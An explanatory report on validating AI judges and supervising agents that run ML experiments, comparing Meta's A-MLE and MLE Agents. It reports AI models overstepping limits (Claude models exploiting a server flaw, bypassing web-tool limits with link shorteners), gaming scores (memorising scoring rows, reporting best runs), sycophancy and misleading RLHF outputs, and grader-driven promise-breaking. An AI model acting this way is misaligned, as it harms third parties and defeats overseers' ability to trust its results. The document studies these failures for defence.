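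The team repeats the comparison, leaving out each of the other two moderators in turn. Because it runs three tests, it uses a stricter threshold for significance. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the moderators, here two of three. If all three comparisons came out like Ana's, the AI would pass with the allowance for skilled annotators but fail with the allowance for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, so a team that cares more about expert judgment than about cost should choose a smaller one.

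Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, which is the task most like preference scoring. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. The news site should therefore test its judge separately on accuracy and tone.

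Large rating projects often can't meet the test's requirement that the same people judge every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (*ALTRA-TEST*, November 2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets failed to meet it or a similar requirement in another test. Their AltRA-Test can be used without records of who gave which judgment.

One test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human judgments for each and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then swaps one of the three judgments for the AI's and measures agreement again. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If alpha among people is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha for the panel that includes the AI must stay above 0.56.

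In simulations with 100 items and known correct answers, the test accepted 88% of AI judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When each model used its best prompting method, 95 passed, but that figure is generous because each model had several attempts.

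Passing the test means less for preferences than for most other judgments. Human agreement (alpha) was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets, and it was 0.01 for synthetic speech. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in the simulations an AI that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. If the news site's raters can't agree on which notice is better, the site should improve its criteria before it considers replacing the raters.

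A model can also pass the test against the whole group of raters but agree poorly with some of them. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The test also can't detect errors that the AI shares with people, because it only measures agreement with them.

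### Biases in AI judges

An AI judge can have consistent preferences unrelated to quality. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking for "authority" bias, towards answers that appeal to impressive sources, and "beauty" bias, towards attractive presentation. Judges may also favour the longer answer, the one they see first, or text from their own model family.

People have similar weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, long or flattering. They also describe a model that learned to write longer, worse answers after training on upvotes from a question-and-answer site.

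A bias can do more harm in training when it is consistent. If one rater slightly overvalues politeness and another undervalues it, their errors partly cancel when the reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. But if a single judge always favours length, the reward model learns to favour it too. McAleese and colleagues raise the same concern about critics, which may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

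A team can measure a judge's bias by changing only the feature it suspects of causing the bias. The news site could show its judge 200 pairs of notices in both orders. If the winner changes on 30 pairs, order decides the verdict on 15% of the pairs, and the site can count those pairs as ties. It can also add a polite sentence with no information to one notice in each pair and see how often the verdict changes.

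Bai and colleagues also got a more robust reward model by varying the instructions, drawing from all 16 principles instead of using one for every comparison. They kept the AI's confidence in each choice so that a narrow preference would count for less than a strong one. When the AI reasoned step by step, it became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained model's responses became more extreme.

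### Training against a checker that makes mistakes

Training can pass a rater's biases on to the model. The best-known example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people rating Anthropic's models were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when bias in the preference data makes a model more sycophantic.

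High satisfaction scores can hide misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In one of the study's three sets of tests, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes errors harder for people to catch. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They weren't told whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The last two columns below count only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

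| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The raters who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, but that code was harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

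Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in the blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The human verdicts in the table still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

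Højmark and colleagues studied a different risk, that a model may behave well only because its grader rewards good behaviour. Nobody can detect this when the grader rewards what the developers want, as it usually does. The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. The researchers can measure how strongly the model follows the grader by comparing how the two copies behave.

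In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The researchers compared early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%.

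The documents about a grader that rewards honesty caused the large change in the late version. The documents about finishing the task had little effect on its honesty, since it had broken the promise about as often before training on any documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a much larger gap for the late version.

The researchers found a similar trend in choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law.

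These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and public models also receive safety training. Højmark and colleagues checked several explanations for the trend, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

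*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a model's sensitivity to its evaluator as a remedy. The method adds labels during training to describe how strict the evaluator is, then runs the finished model with a "strict" label. In an experiment with a flawed reward, ordinary training left the model wrongly agreeing 47.9% of the time. The labels cut this to 21.6% on average and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Results varied widely because three of the nine runs kept the original habit of agreeing. Even where the method worked, errors rose again when the label described a more lenient evaluator.

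## Supervising an agent that runs training experiments

An agent that improves a model by running experiments works to raise a score. It builds each change on the earlier changes it kept, so over a month it may make hundreds of decisions that depend on one another. A team can have an engineer approve the work at fixed points, or it can let the agent run and change its instructions when the work goes wrong.

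Engineers at Meta have tried both approaches on the company's ranking models. A ranking model predicts how likely a person is to click on each item a product could show, or to take further action on it. The product uses those predictions to order the items. Engineers train and test these models on records of what users did.

### A-MLE stops at every stage

A-MLE, the agent in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, works on models that rank advertisements. There are dozens of them, and one round of improvement on one model takes a senior engineer days to weeks, so ideas that work on one model are slow to reach the others. An engineer starts a session by choosing a model, an objective and an amount of computing. The session then has four checkpoints:

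1. The agent reads the model's settings, its recent scores and the record of past attempts, and proposes a few changes with a reason for each. The engineer approves a proposal or substitutes a different idea.
2. The agent plans which experiments to run, and in what order, within the available computing. The engineer confirms the plan and the computing it will use.
3. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, runs automatic tests and a short trial, and launches the full training jobs. It retries failed jobs up to a limit and analyses the results. The engineer confirms the results and the statistics.
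4. The agent writes a proposal to launch the improved model. The engineer revises it and sends it through the company's usual review.

At each checkpoint the engineer can also end the session. The agent saves the outcome, good or bad, in a shared record that sessions on other models can use.

A-MLE's agent writes its code after the second checkpoint and finishes training before the third, so no engineer has to look at the code before training. The developers argue that the checkpoints limit the damage from any single bad decision, and give the example of catching a made-up code change before training starts. But according to the paper's list of failures, automatic checks catch calls to functions that don't exist.

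Two errors on the same list differ in how easily a reviewer could notice them. Sometimes the agent promoted a change after a single lucky run, which an engineer at the third checkpoint could question after reading the statistics. At other times the agent mistook a fault in the computing system for a failed experiment and abandoned a good idea. The engineer might never hear of that idea, since the agent would not present it as a result.

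It is hard to tell how much A-MLE helps. The paper reports that engineers completed "multiple times" as many experiments per week, that training runs finished without human help more often, and that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals at a "much higher" rate, but it gives no absolute figures. Reviewers praised the proposals for their statistics and documentation. These are real advantages, but good presentation may also lead reviewers to approve a proposal more readily than the results justify.

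The paper reports that in offline tests, which use stored data, the agent's best exploration reduced prediction error on one small experimental model by 2.56%, compared with 0.44% for a simpler exploration. It reports no gains from tests on live users.

### MLE Agents keeps running

The system in *MLE Agents* improves the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type. It works with a human on the loop, whereas A-MLE keeps a human in the loop.

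At the start of each round, the harness collects the model's current settings, recent successes and failures, a list of ideas that didn't work, and any directions from the engineers. The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, searches papers and code for ideas and chooses about seven changes. Parallel calls to the same model then write the code, one change per candidate.

The harness trains the candidates at the same time, along with a "variance probe", a repeat run that shows how much the score varies by chance. Each job uses 64 GPUs. When the jobs finish, the harness keeps every candidate that beats the probe by a fixed margin and adds the others to the list of failures. The next round begins without anyone's approval.

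The engineers defined the score that the agent tries to lower:

score = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × follow-up error

Both errors are normalized entropies, which compare the model's predictions with those of a rule that always predicts the average rate. A value of 1 means the model is no better than that rule, and lower values are better. The click error measures how well the model predicts whether people click, and the follow-up error measures how well it predicts what they do afterwards. The engineers gave the follow-up error more weight because improvements in it had matched results on live users more closely in earlier experiments.

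In 31 days the agent completed 1,097 candidates and kept 325, though some of those may have passed by chance. The score fell from 0.661 to 0.639. After an engineer reviewed the final model, the team ran an online A/B test for more than a week. The new model increased search volume by 0.23%, and the true increase was probably between 0.08% and 0.38%. Several of the successful changes were designs the team had never tried.

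The agent didn't do this unaided. The paper describes four kinds of human intervention during the development of the system's two versions:

- Engineers suggested ideas when progress stalled, such as a type of network that processes numerical summaries of content.
- They added failed directions to the list of ideas to avoid when the agent kept repeating them. In the first version, the agent tried eight changes to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights, and all eight failed. The engineers then told it to work on the model's architecture instead.
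- They replaced the objective after finding that it rewarded the wrong thing.
- They tightened the training settings so that the agent's candidates would remain practical to deploy.

None of these interventions paused the agent, because each took effect in the next round. The paper doesn't report how often engineers intervened during the 31-day campaign or how many hours they spent, so the campaign's human labour can't be compared with A-MLE's.

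### The objective that rewarded easy predictions

The third intervention probably mattered most, because the objective determines which changes are kept in every later round. The first version of the objective was click AUPRC, which measures how well a model separates the results people click from those they ignore. The engineers found that it gave too much weight to easily predicted cases, in which people were navigating directly to something they already had in mind. The agent's gains on this measure didn't reliably carry over to live users.

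The news site could make the same mistake with its abuse filter. Suppose its test set contains 1,000 abusive comments, of which 800 are obvious, repeating a few well-known insults, and 200 are subtle. The current filter catches 640 of the obvious comments and 100 of the subtle ones, for a recall of 74%. An agent finds a change that lets the filter catch all 800 obvious comments but only 80 subtle ones. Recall rises to 88%, but the filter is now worse at finding the abuse that moderators need help with.

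An engineer who approved one candidate at a time might not notice if the offline gains failed to carry over to the live site, because each accepted change would raise the offline score. Someone has to compare the offline gains with results on the live site, or at least examine which cases produce them.

The system kept 15.6% of candidates before the engineers changed the objective and 29.6% afterward. They had also started running candidates in parallel and shortened the information they gave the agent, so the rise can't be credited to any one change. Candidates also had to pass a different test in each version, so the two percentages are hard to compare.

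The new objective still didn't account for speed. In the online test, the improved model made search suggestions take longer to appear. The agent couldn't have considered this, because its score contained only prediction errors. Meta's team saw the delay because the online test measured it, and had to weigh it against the extra searches. The paper doesn't report how long the delay was.

| Step | A-MLE, for ads | MLE Agents, for search |
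|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | The agent proposes, and an engineer approves or replaces | The agent chooses, and engineers can add ideas or rule them out |
| Spending computing time | An engineer confirms each plan | The agent launches each round itself |
| Judging results | An engineer confirms the agent's analysis | A fixed threshold decides |
| When no engineer is available | The work waits at the next checkpoint | The work continues |
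| Before release | An engineer revises the proposal and sends it to review | An engineer reviews the final model, and the team tests it online |

These papers can't show which design is better. They cover different models and report different measures, and neither team tried the other's method on its own model. In both, Meta employees describe systems that Meta built, so outside replications would be valuable.

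### What approving every candidate would cost

An engineer who spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 1,097 search candidates before it trained would have needed about 183 hours, roughly full-time work for the month.

Those ten minutes of review cost much less than the training they precede. An average run took 4.02 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 257 GPU-hours, which is a slight overestimate because the recorded times include delays before and after training. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and an engineer costs $150, a run costs about $514 and a review costs $25. The reviews would pay for themselves if the engineer correctly cancelled about one run in twenty (25 / 514 ≈ 0.05).

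To cancel the roughly 70% of candidates that failed, the engineer would have to recognise them in advance. Several of the successful designs were new to the team, so someone who rejected unfamiliar ideas might have cancelled some of the best candidates.

For a small model, it makes more sense to let the agent experiment first and have a person review the changes it keeps. If the news site's filter trains in one hour on one GPU, a run costs $2, while a ten-minute review costs more than $24.

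The delay while an agent waits for approval may matter more than the time an engineer spends reviewing. The search agent completed 131 rounds in 31 days, or one every 5.7 hours, including nights and weekends. If each round had needed approval, and an engineer had reliably approved one batch each morning and another late each afternoon, the agent would have completed only 44 rounds in 22 working days, about a third as many.

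A-MLE reduces review time by having engineers approve plans that can cover many runs. If each plan covered 20 experiments and each of its four checkpoints took 15 minutes, 1,097 candidates would require about 55 plans and 55 hours of review. But the engineer would see less of each experiment.

Supervising an agent at a high level can waste time too. The first version of MLE Agents ran one experiment at a time, and each took six to ten hours, so the eight failed optimizer changes took two to three days. Regular check-ins might have ended that streak earlier. In the 31-day campaign, the agent found its best model well before the end, and later rounds did not improve on it. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, so each extra day used about 11,600.

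Approving each run is most useful when runs are few and expensive and an engineer can often predict which will fail. Steering works better for many cheap runs with a trustworthy score, the conditions under which Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch worked well. Many teams will want something in between.

### Approving the plan and the budget

Meta (2026) describes such a design, the Ranking Engineer Agent, built by many of the same engineers as A-MLE. The agent proposes a set of experiments and estimates how much GPU time they will take, and an engineer confirms the approach before the agent starts. The agent tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and then uses the rest of the GPU budget on the best candidates.

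The agent shuts down while a training job runs, and a background system restarts it when the job finishes, so it can continue for weeks without constant supervision. It handles routine failures by consulting a list of known problems, and runs pause or stop when they reach set thresholds.

Meta reports that three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, work that previously took two engineers per model. It also says that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, but does not explain how it measured accuracy. These figures don't show how many of the proposals improved results for live users.

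The team must also decide who can start a test on live users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that divides the work between two agents. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes and score them on stored data. The other ranks the candidates once a day and decides which to test live and which live tests to end. Both use a shared journal of past experiments and their results.

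The YouTube agents' instructions include limits, such as allowing a particular metric to rise by no more than 1%. A language model can misread or misapply an instruction, so a team that gives an agent this much authority should also have separate software enforce the limits.

*AutoLR* (2026), also about recommendation models, leaves both decisions to people. Engineers choose which candidates go to live tests, and a launch review decides whether to release a model to all users. This arrangement is safer for the news site because even a limited live test of its filter could remove real people's comments.

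### Writing the agent's instructions

A team should settle the agent's goal and limits before it starts. For the comment filter, the written instructions could look like this:

| Item | Comment filter |
|---|---|
| Objective | Catch more of the abusive comments in the human-labelled test set, reporting obvious and subtle abuse separately |
| Guardrail metrics | Precision stays at 0.80 or higher; recall falls by no more than one point in any language; scoring a comment takes at most 5% longer than it does now |
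| Budget | 500 GPU-hours over ten days |
| Permissions | Read a fixed copy of the comments, edit a separate copy of the model code, and run up to four jobs at once |
| Off limits | The test labels, the scoring script, the live filter and the open internet |
| Record | One logged change per experiment, including failures |
| Stop conditions | The budget runs out, 30 experiments in a row bring no improvement, or the agent can't continue within its permissions |
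| Human decisions | Any change to these instructions, any live test, and the release |

A guardrail metric is a number that must stay within a limit while the agent improves something else. Wang and colleagues express this mathematically as maximising a measure of user satisfaction subject to limits on costs such as training. If the objective in *MLE Agents* had included a limit on response time, the agent could have rejected slow models before the online test.

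Each guardrail should compare the candidate with the model the team started from. If it uses only the previous version for comparison, small losses can accumulate. A hundred changes that each slow the filter by 0.1% would all pass a limit of 1% per change, but together they would make it about 10% slower.

The team should reconsider the objective after each online test. If offline gains in catching subtle abuse reduce readers' complaints but gains on obvious insults don't, the team can give subtle abuse more weight. Meta's engineers chose their weights of 0.3 and 0.7 based on this kind of evidence.

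Retries also need a limit. During the 31-day campaign, 2,798 training attempts failed or had to be retried, mostly because of temporary faults in the computing system. These attempts used about 600 job-hours, roughly a tenth of the total. MLE Agents resubmits such a job at most twice, and A-MLE also caps its retries.

Before giving an agent open-ended work, a team can test whether it knows how to operate the training system. Meta tested A-MLE first on answering questions about a model's settings and tools, then on completing a fixed workflow such as retraining the current model, and finally on looking for improvements. On the questions, a general agent with tools but no knowledge of Meta's ranking models scored 16%, while the agent with that knowledge scored 68%.

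These tests need repeating whenever the team changes the underlying language model. In one of A-MLE's comparisons, some models couldn't run the workflows at all and made up job numbers. Pressure in the prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.0 to its largest improvement but made GPT-5 more cautious. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to test the prompt and the model together.

### Keeping a record the agent and the engineers can use

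Engineers can't steer an agent well if they don't know what it tried. MLE Agents stores a row for every candidate with the idea, code version, training job, scores and decision to keep or reject it. It also limits each experiment to one coherent change. If the news site's agent altered the training data and the optimizer together, engineers couldn't tell which change had improved the filter.

The system also saves each accepted change as an atomic commit, a separate step in the code's history. Engineers can replay the model's development one change at a time, or try removing a change they suspect. The search agent once kept a change to how the model combined features and reversed it only after 18 later experiments showed it had made the model worse. According to the paper, the agent doesn't correct such mistakes consistently, so engineers need to be able to find them too.

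The list of failed ideas used by MLE Agents reduced how often the agent repeated itself but did not stop repetition completely. Each entry includes how much worse the model became. For example, one change to an optimizer setting increased the error by 6.2%.

An entry should also give the date and the model version, because an idea that failed on an old version may work on a new one. A-MLE struggled on models that had recently changed, because its ideas suited the earlier version. The list should also separate crashes from failed ideas, since a job that ended because a machine broke down provides no evidence about the idea.

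Engineers should have the full record, but the agent should get a shorter version. When the first version of MLE Agents received its entire history, about a third of its code changes were malformed. That share fell to 0.8% after the engineers shortened the history and set strict rules for the output. Wang and colleagues found that their agent began making things up when its input reached about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They split the work among several specialised agents, each with only the code and tools it needed.

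### Limiting access to the outside world

An agent that runs training experiments may need internet access to read papers or download software, but that access also lets it act on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models did this during tests and everyday work inside the company. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

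Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

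A training agent needs persistence to recover from crashed jobs and missing files, but it may treat a deliberate restriction as another technical fault. Suppose the news site's agent decides it needs more examples of abuse and finds a forum that limits automated downloads. An engineer would probably see that the forum's owners don't want its comments copied, but an agent focused on the score might look for another way to get them.

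The instructions should therefore allow the agent to stop without succeeding. An A-MLE session can end with either a proposal or a documented finding that nothing worked. An agent with the second option has less reason to force its way to a success, though the paper doesn't test this. The news site could add a third ending, in which the agent reports what blocked it and an engineer decides whether to grant access.

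Instructions alone aren't enough to limit what an agent does. Meta confines its Ranking Engineer Agent to the code for ads ranking models, and engineers use a checklist to grant it access before it starts. The news site can go further by giving its agent saved copies of the papers and software it needs and blocking access to everything else. If the agent must use the web, software can restrict it to reading pages on approved sites, and a person can approve any action that submits a form, spends money or uses a password.

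Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this behaviour. Anthropic also introduced measures that detect and block such actions. In a test, these measures blocked every case in the report, but the test doesn't show how well they would handle a workaround that nobody has seen before.

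The team also needs a log of every outside request so that it can find out who was affected. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. The news site may not be covered by that requirement, but if its agent misused another site, it would need the log to tell the owner what had happened.

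## Checking that a reported improvement is real

After a month of experiments, an agent may report hundreds of improvements, and an engineer has to decide which to believe before any of them reach users. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort. Repeating runs can show whether a gain is due to chance, and testing on data the agent never used can show whether the gain carries over. The engineer can then look for signs that the agent raised the score without doing the task. A second AI can share this work, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

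### Could chance explain the gain?

Training the same code twice with different random seeds produces slightly different models, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The harness in *MLE Agents* allows for this variation by comparing each candidate with the variance probe, that round's rerun of the unchanged code. It accepts a change only if the new model's error score is at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's.

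That margin may be lenient. Suppose the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and 0.0005 is the average size of the gap between two identical runs. If s is the standard deviation of those gaps, a measure of their spread, then

average size of the gap = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × s

The margin a change must beat is 0.8 standard deviations, so a change that does nothing would pass about 21% of the time. If none of the 1,097 candidates had any effect, about 230 would still have passed.

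The 21% figure is illustrative and depends on how Meta's engineers chose the margin. They write that they used the average difference across earlier probe runs, but they don't specify whether they ignored the direction of each difference. They probably did, because positive and negative differences would otherwise average out to about zero. If 0.0005 were a full standard deviation, 16% of changes with no effect would pass, rather than 21%. The 21% also applies only to changes with no effect. Many of the agent's ideas made the model worse, and those would pass less often.

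Each round compares all its candidates, usually seven, with the same probe, so chance variation in the probe's score affects them all. If the probe happens to score one standard deviation worse than a typical run, about 45% of worthless candidates pass, or about three in a round of seven. If it scores one standard deviation better, only about 2% pass.

Some of the 325 changes were probably accepted by luck. If each had lowered the error by 0.0005 and the gains had added up, the total would have been about 0.16, but the final model improved by only 0.022. The difference could also arise because similar changes can overlap and the agent did not build on every accepted change. But Meta's engineers acknowledge that some of the changes they retained moved the score the wrong way, and they ask readers to treat the 325 acceptances as "search decisions".

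A stricter margin would reject more worthless changes, but it would also reject useful ones. The table shows this, under the same assumptions about noise, for a change that lowers the error by 0.0012, about the size of the tenth-largest contribution to Meta's final model.

| Rule for accepting a change | Worthless changes that pass | Changes worth 0.0012 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the probe by 0.0005 | 21% | 87% |
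| Beat the probe by 0.00125 (two standard deviations) | 2% | 47% |
| Beat the probe by 0.0005, then do it again with fresh runs | 5% | 75% |

Testing twice keeps many more useful changes than a strict margin does. The second test needs a new probe as well as a new training run, because reusing an unlucky probe would favour the same candidate twice. Retesting 325 changes this way would add about 370 runs to the campaign's 1,252, an increase of about 30%.

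Noise can also hide a good idea. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding from one training run, in which an update had succeeded in none of 14 tests. When the researchers repeated the update with five random seeds, its success rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.86. A team that drops every idea after one failed run will lose some good ones, and an agent working from a list of past failures will then be less likely to try them again.

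Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built checks for chance improvements into a system in which an agent develops control software for spacecraft. Before each run, the agent must write down a numerical result that would count as failure. When the search ends, the system measures how much scores vary between random seeds on that problem. It then reruns the best version with new seeds and requires the improvement to exceed that variation by a fixed margin. Finally, it removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter.

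Jain and Linares also compared the agent with a random search over the same settings. On a simulated docking problem, the random search found no usable controller, while the agent's controller stayed out of the forbidden zone with every seed. They tested only two problems, but Meta's team could easily adopt the last step, since it already saves each accepted change separately.

### Testing on data the agent has not used

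Reruns deal with luck in training, but a change can also score well by luck on a particular test set. Meta's harness scored every candidate on the same two fixed sets of 131,072 and 55,234 examples. Across a thousand candidates, an agent could collect changes that happen to suit those examples and help nowhere else. Researchers disagree about how common this overfitting is in agents' work.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little overfitting under normal conditions. They had Claude-based agents improve models on eight tasks, from predicting incomes to generating images. The agents could get scores on validation data but could not see the examples, and the researchers kept a separate held-out set to themselves. Improvements on the validation data generally carried over to the held-out data. When the researchers gave the agents the validation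 examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, saw signs of overfitting without any such instruction. Their agents chose examples for training a language model in mathematics. The agents could see scores on one year's problems from a mathematics competition, while the researchers tested the models on the next year's problems. Late in the search, the average score rose from 47.8% to 54.4% on the visible problems but fell from 46.7% to 41.1% on the hidden ones. The final models still beat a baseline trained on randomly chosen examples, which scored 33.3% on the hidden problems.

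The difference probably has to do with test size. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per task, whereas each year's competition has 30 problems. The drop Ding and colleagues saw averaged fewer than two problems over three runs, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that a team with a small test set should worry more about reusing it.

A team can limit overfitting by giving the agent less information. Bertran and colleagues tried a version in which the agent learned only whether each model beat the best one so far, without seeing any score. The agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. This restriction also makes it possible to calculate how far the test can mislead. With at least 95% probability, the measured accuracy at each improvement is within this margin of the true accuracy:

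margin = √( ln(2N / d) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of test examples, N is the number of yes-or-no histories that could have led to a given improvement, and d is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, N for the seventh improvement is about 14 million and d is 0.05 / 7, so the margin is 4.7 percentage points. If the team used the 5,000 examples only once, for a single model, the same kind of calculation would give a margin of 1.9 points.

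Held-out data no longer count as held out once someone acts on the result. If the news site tests its agent's filter on 500 reserved comments and sends the agent back to improve it because the score is too low, it should test the next version on 500 different comments. Ding and colleagues explicitly adopt this rule. The site can easily get new test data by labelling comments that readers posted after the agent finished, which also ensures the agent didn't train on them.

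Agents given the same task can differ widely in how much they need this check. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve unattended runs on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent avoided changes that might not generalise, even when this lowered its score, while another raised its score as far as it could and memorised the rows used for scoring. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs. Held-out data confirmed that the best result was real, with about a tenth of the error of the production system it later replaced.

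### Confirming the result on live users

Gains on stored data, including a held-out set, don't always carry over to live users. In Meta's online test of the agent's final model, searches rose by 0.23%. If the new model had been no better than the old one, a gain that large would occur by chance only about once in 750 tests. The agent's model also beat a refreshed version of the old ranker.

The online test is convincing because the team made one comparison, on behaviour that the agent could not have used during its search. It doesn't show which of the accepted changes helped, because users saw them all together. If a team runs many online tests and releases whatever wins, the win may again be due to chance. With 20 models that are no better than the current one, and a 2.5% chance that each looks like a clear winner, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

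The news site can get much of the benefit without removing anyone's comments. It can run the new filter alongside the old one and have moderators judge only the comments on which the two disagree, without knowing which filter made which decision. Exactly one filter is right about each of those comments. If the filters were equally good, the new one would be right about 50 times in 100 disagreements, and the chance of it being right 60 or more times would be about 3%.

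Even a confirmed gain may hold only under the conditions of the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that worked on an AI safety problem, getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a team that develops a method on a small model should repeat the test at the size it plans to release.

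### Did the agent earn the score?

A gain that appears in every rerun can still be false. Test examples may have ended up in the training data, the agent may have reported only its best runs, or it may have changed the code that computes the score. These problems can arise without bad intent. For example, an agent that collects more abusive comments from the web as training data could easily pick up copies of the test comments.

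An agent can make an unchanged model look improved by training it several times and reporting only the best result. Under the assumptions used earlier for Meta's search model, the best of ten identical runs would score about 0.0007 better than the average run, enough to exceed the 0.0005 margin.

Software can catch the simpler cases by searching the training data for test comments and near-copies of them, and by comparing the number of training jobs the agent launched with the number it reported. An engineer can also rescore the final model with the original scoring script on a machine the agent can't access. Catching subtler violations requires a person or an AI model to read the transcript.

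Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether AI monitors can find rule violations in agents' transcripts. It contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 long machine-learning tasks, and every transcript includes at least one violation. In 41 of them, the agents broke the rules on their own. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert a violation into an existing run and adjust the later outputs to match. The monitors had to identify the exact commands at fault. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number at fault is one.

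Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1 score of the eight models tested, 64.9. On average, it found 73% of the faulty commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were faulty. Its F1 is lower than both figures because Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each transcript and then averaged the scores. Muse Wonder came second with 61.5, and the weakest model scored 32.3.

These scores don't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent, because HackBench has no clean transcripts. That rate matters a great deal to a team whose agents rarely cheat, since most of its alarms could be false. The scores may also be too high, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, screened the transcripts for naturally occurring violations before people audited them, and the benchmark leaves out any it missed.

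People can't simply take over reading the transcripts. The median transcript is 1,064,400 characters long. At six characters per word, counting spaces, and 250 words per minute, reading it would take nearly 12 hours, and code and logs are slower to read than prose. A reviewer could instead start with the commands that a monitor flags, then read every command that touched the scoring code, the test data or the reported results. Judging those commands still takes knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues mention a contest to train small language models quickly, in which the evaluation group METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate brittle gains from legitimate ones.

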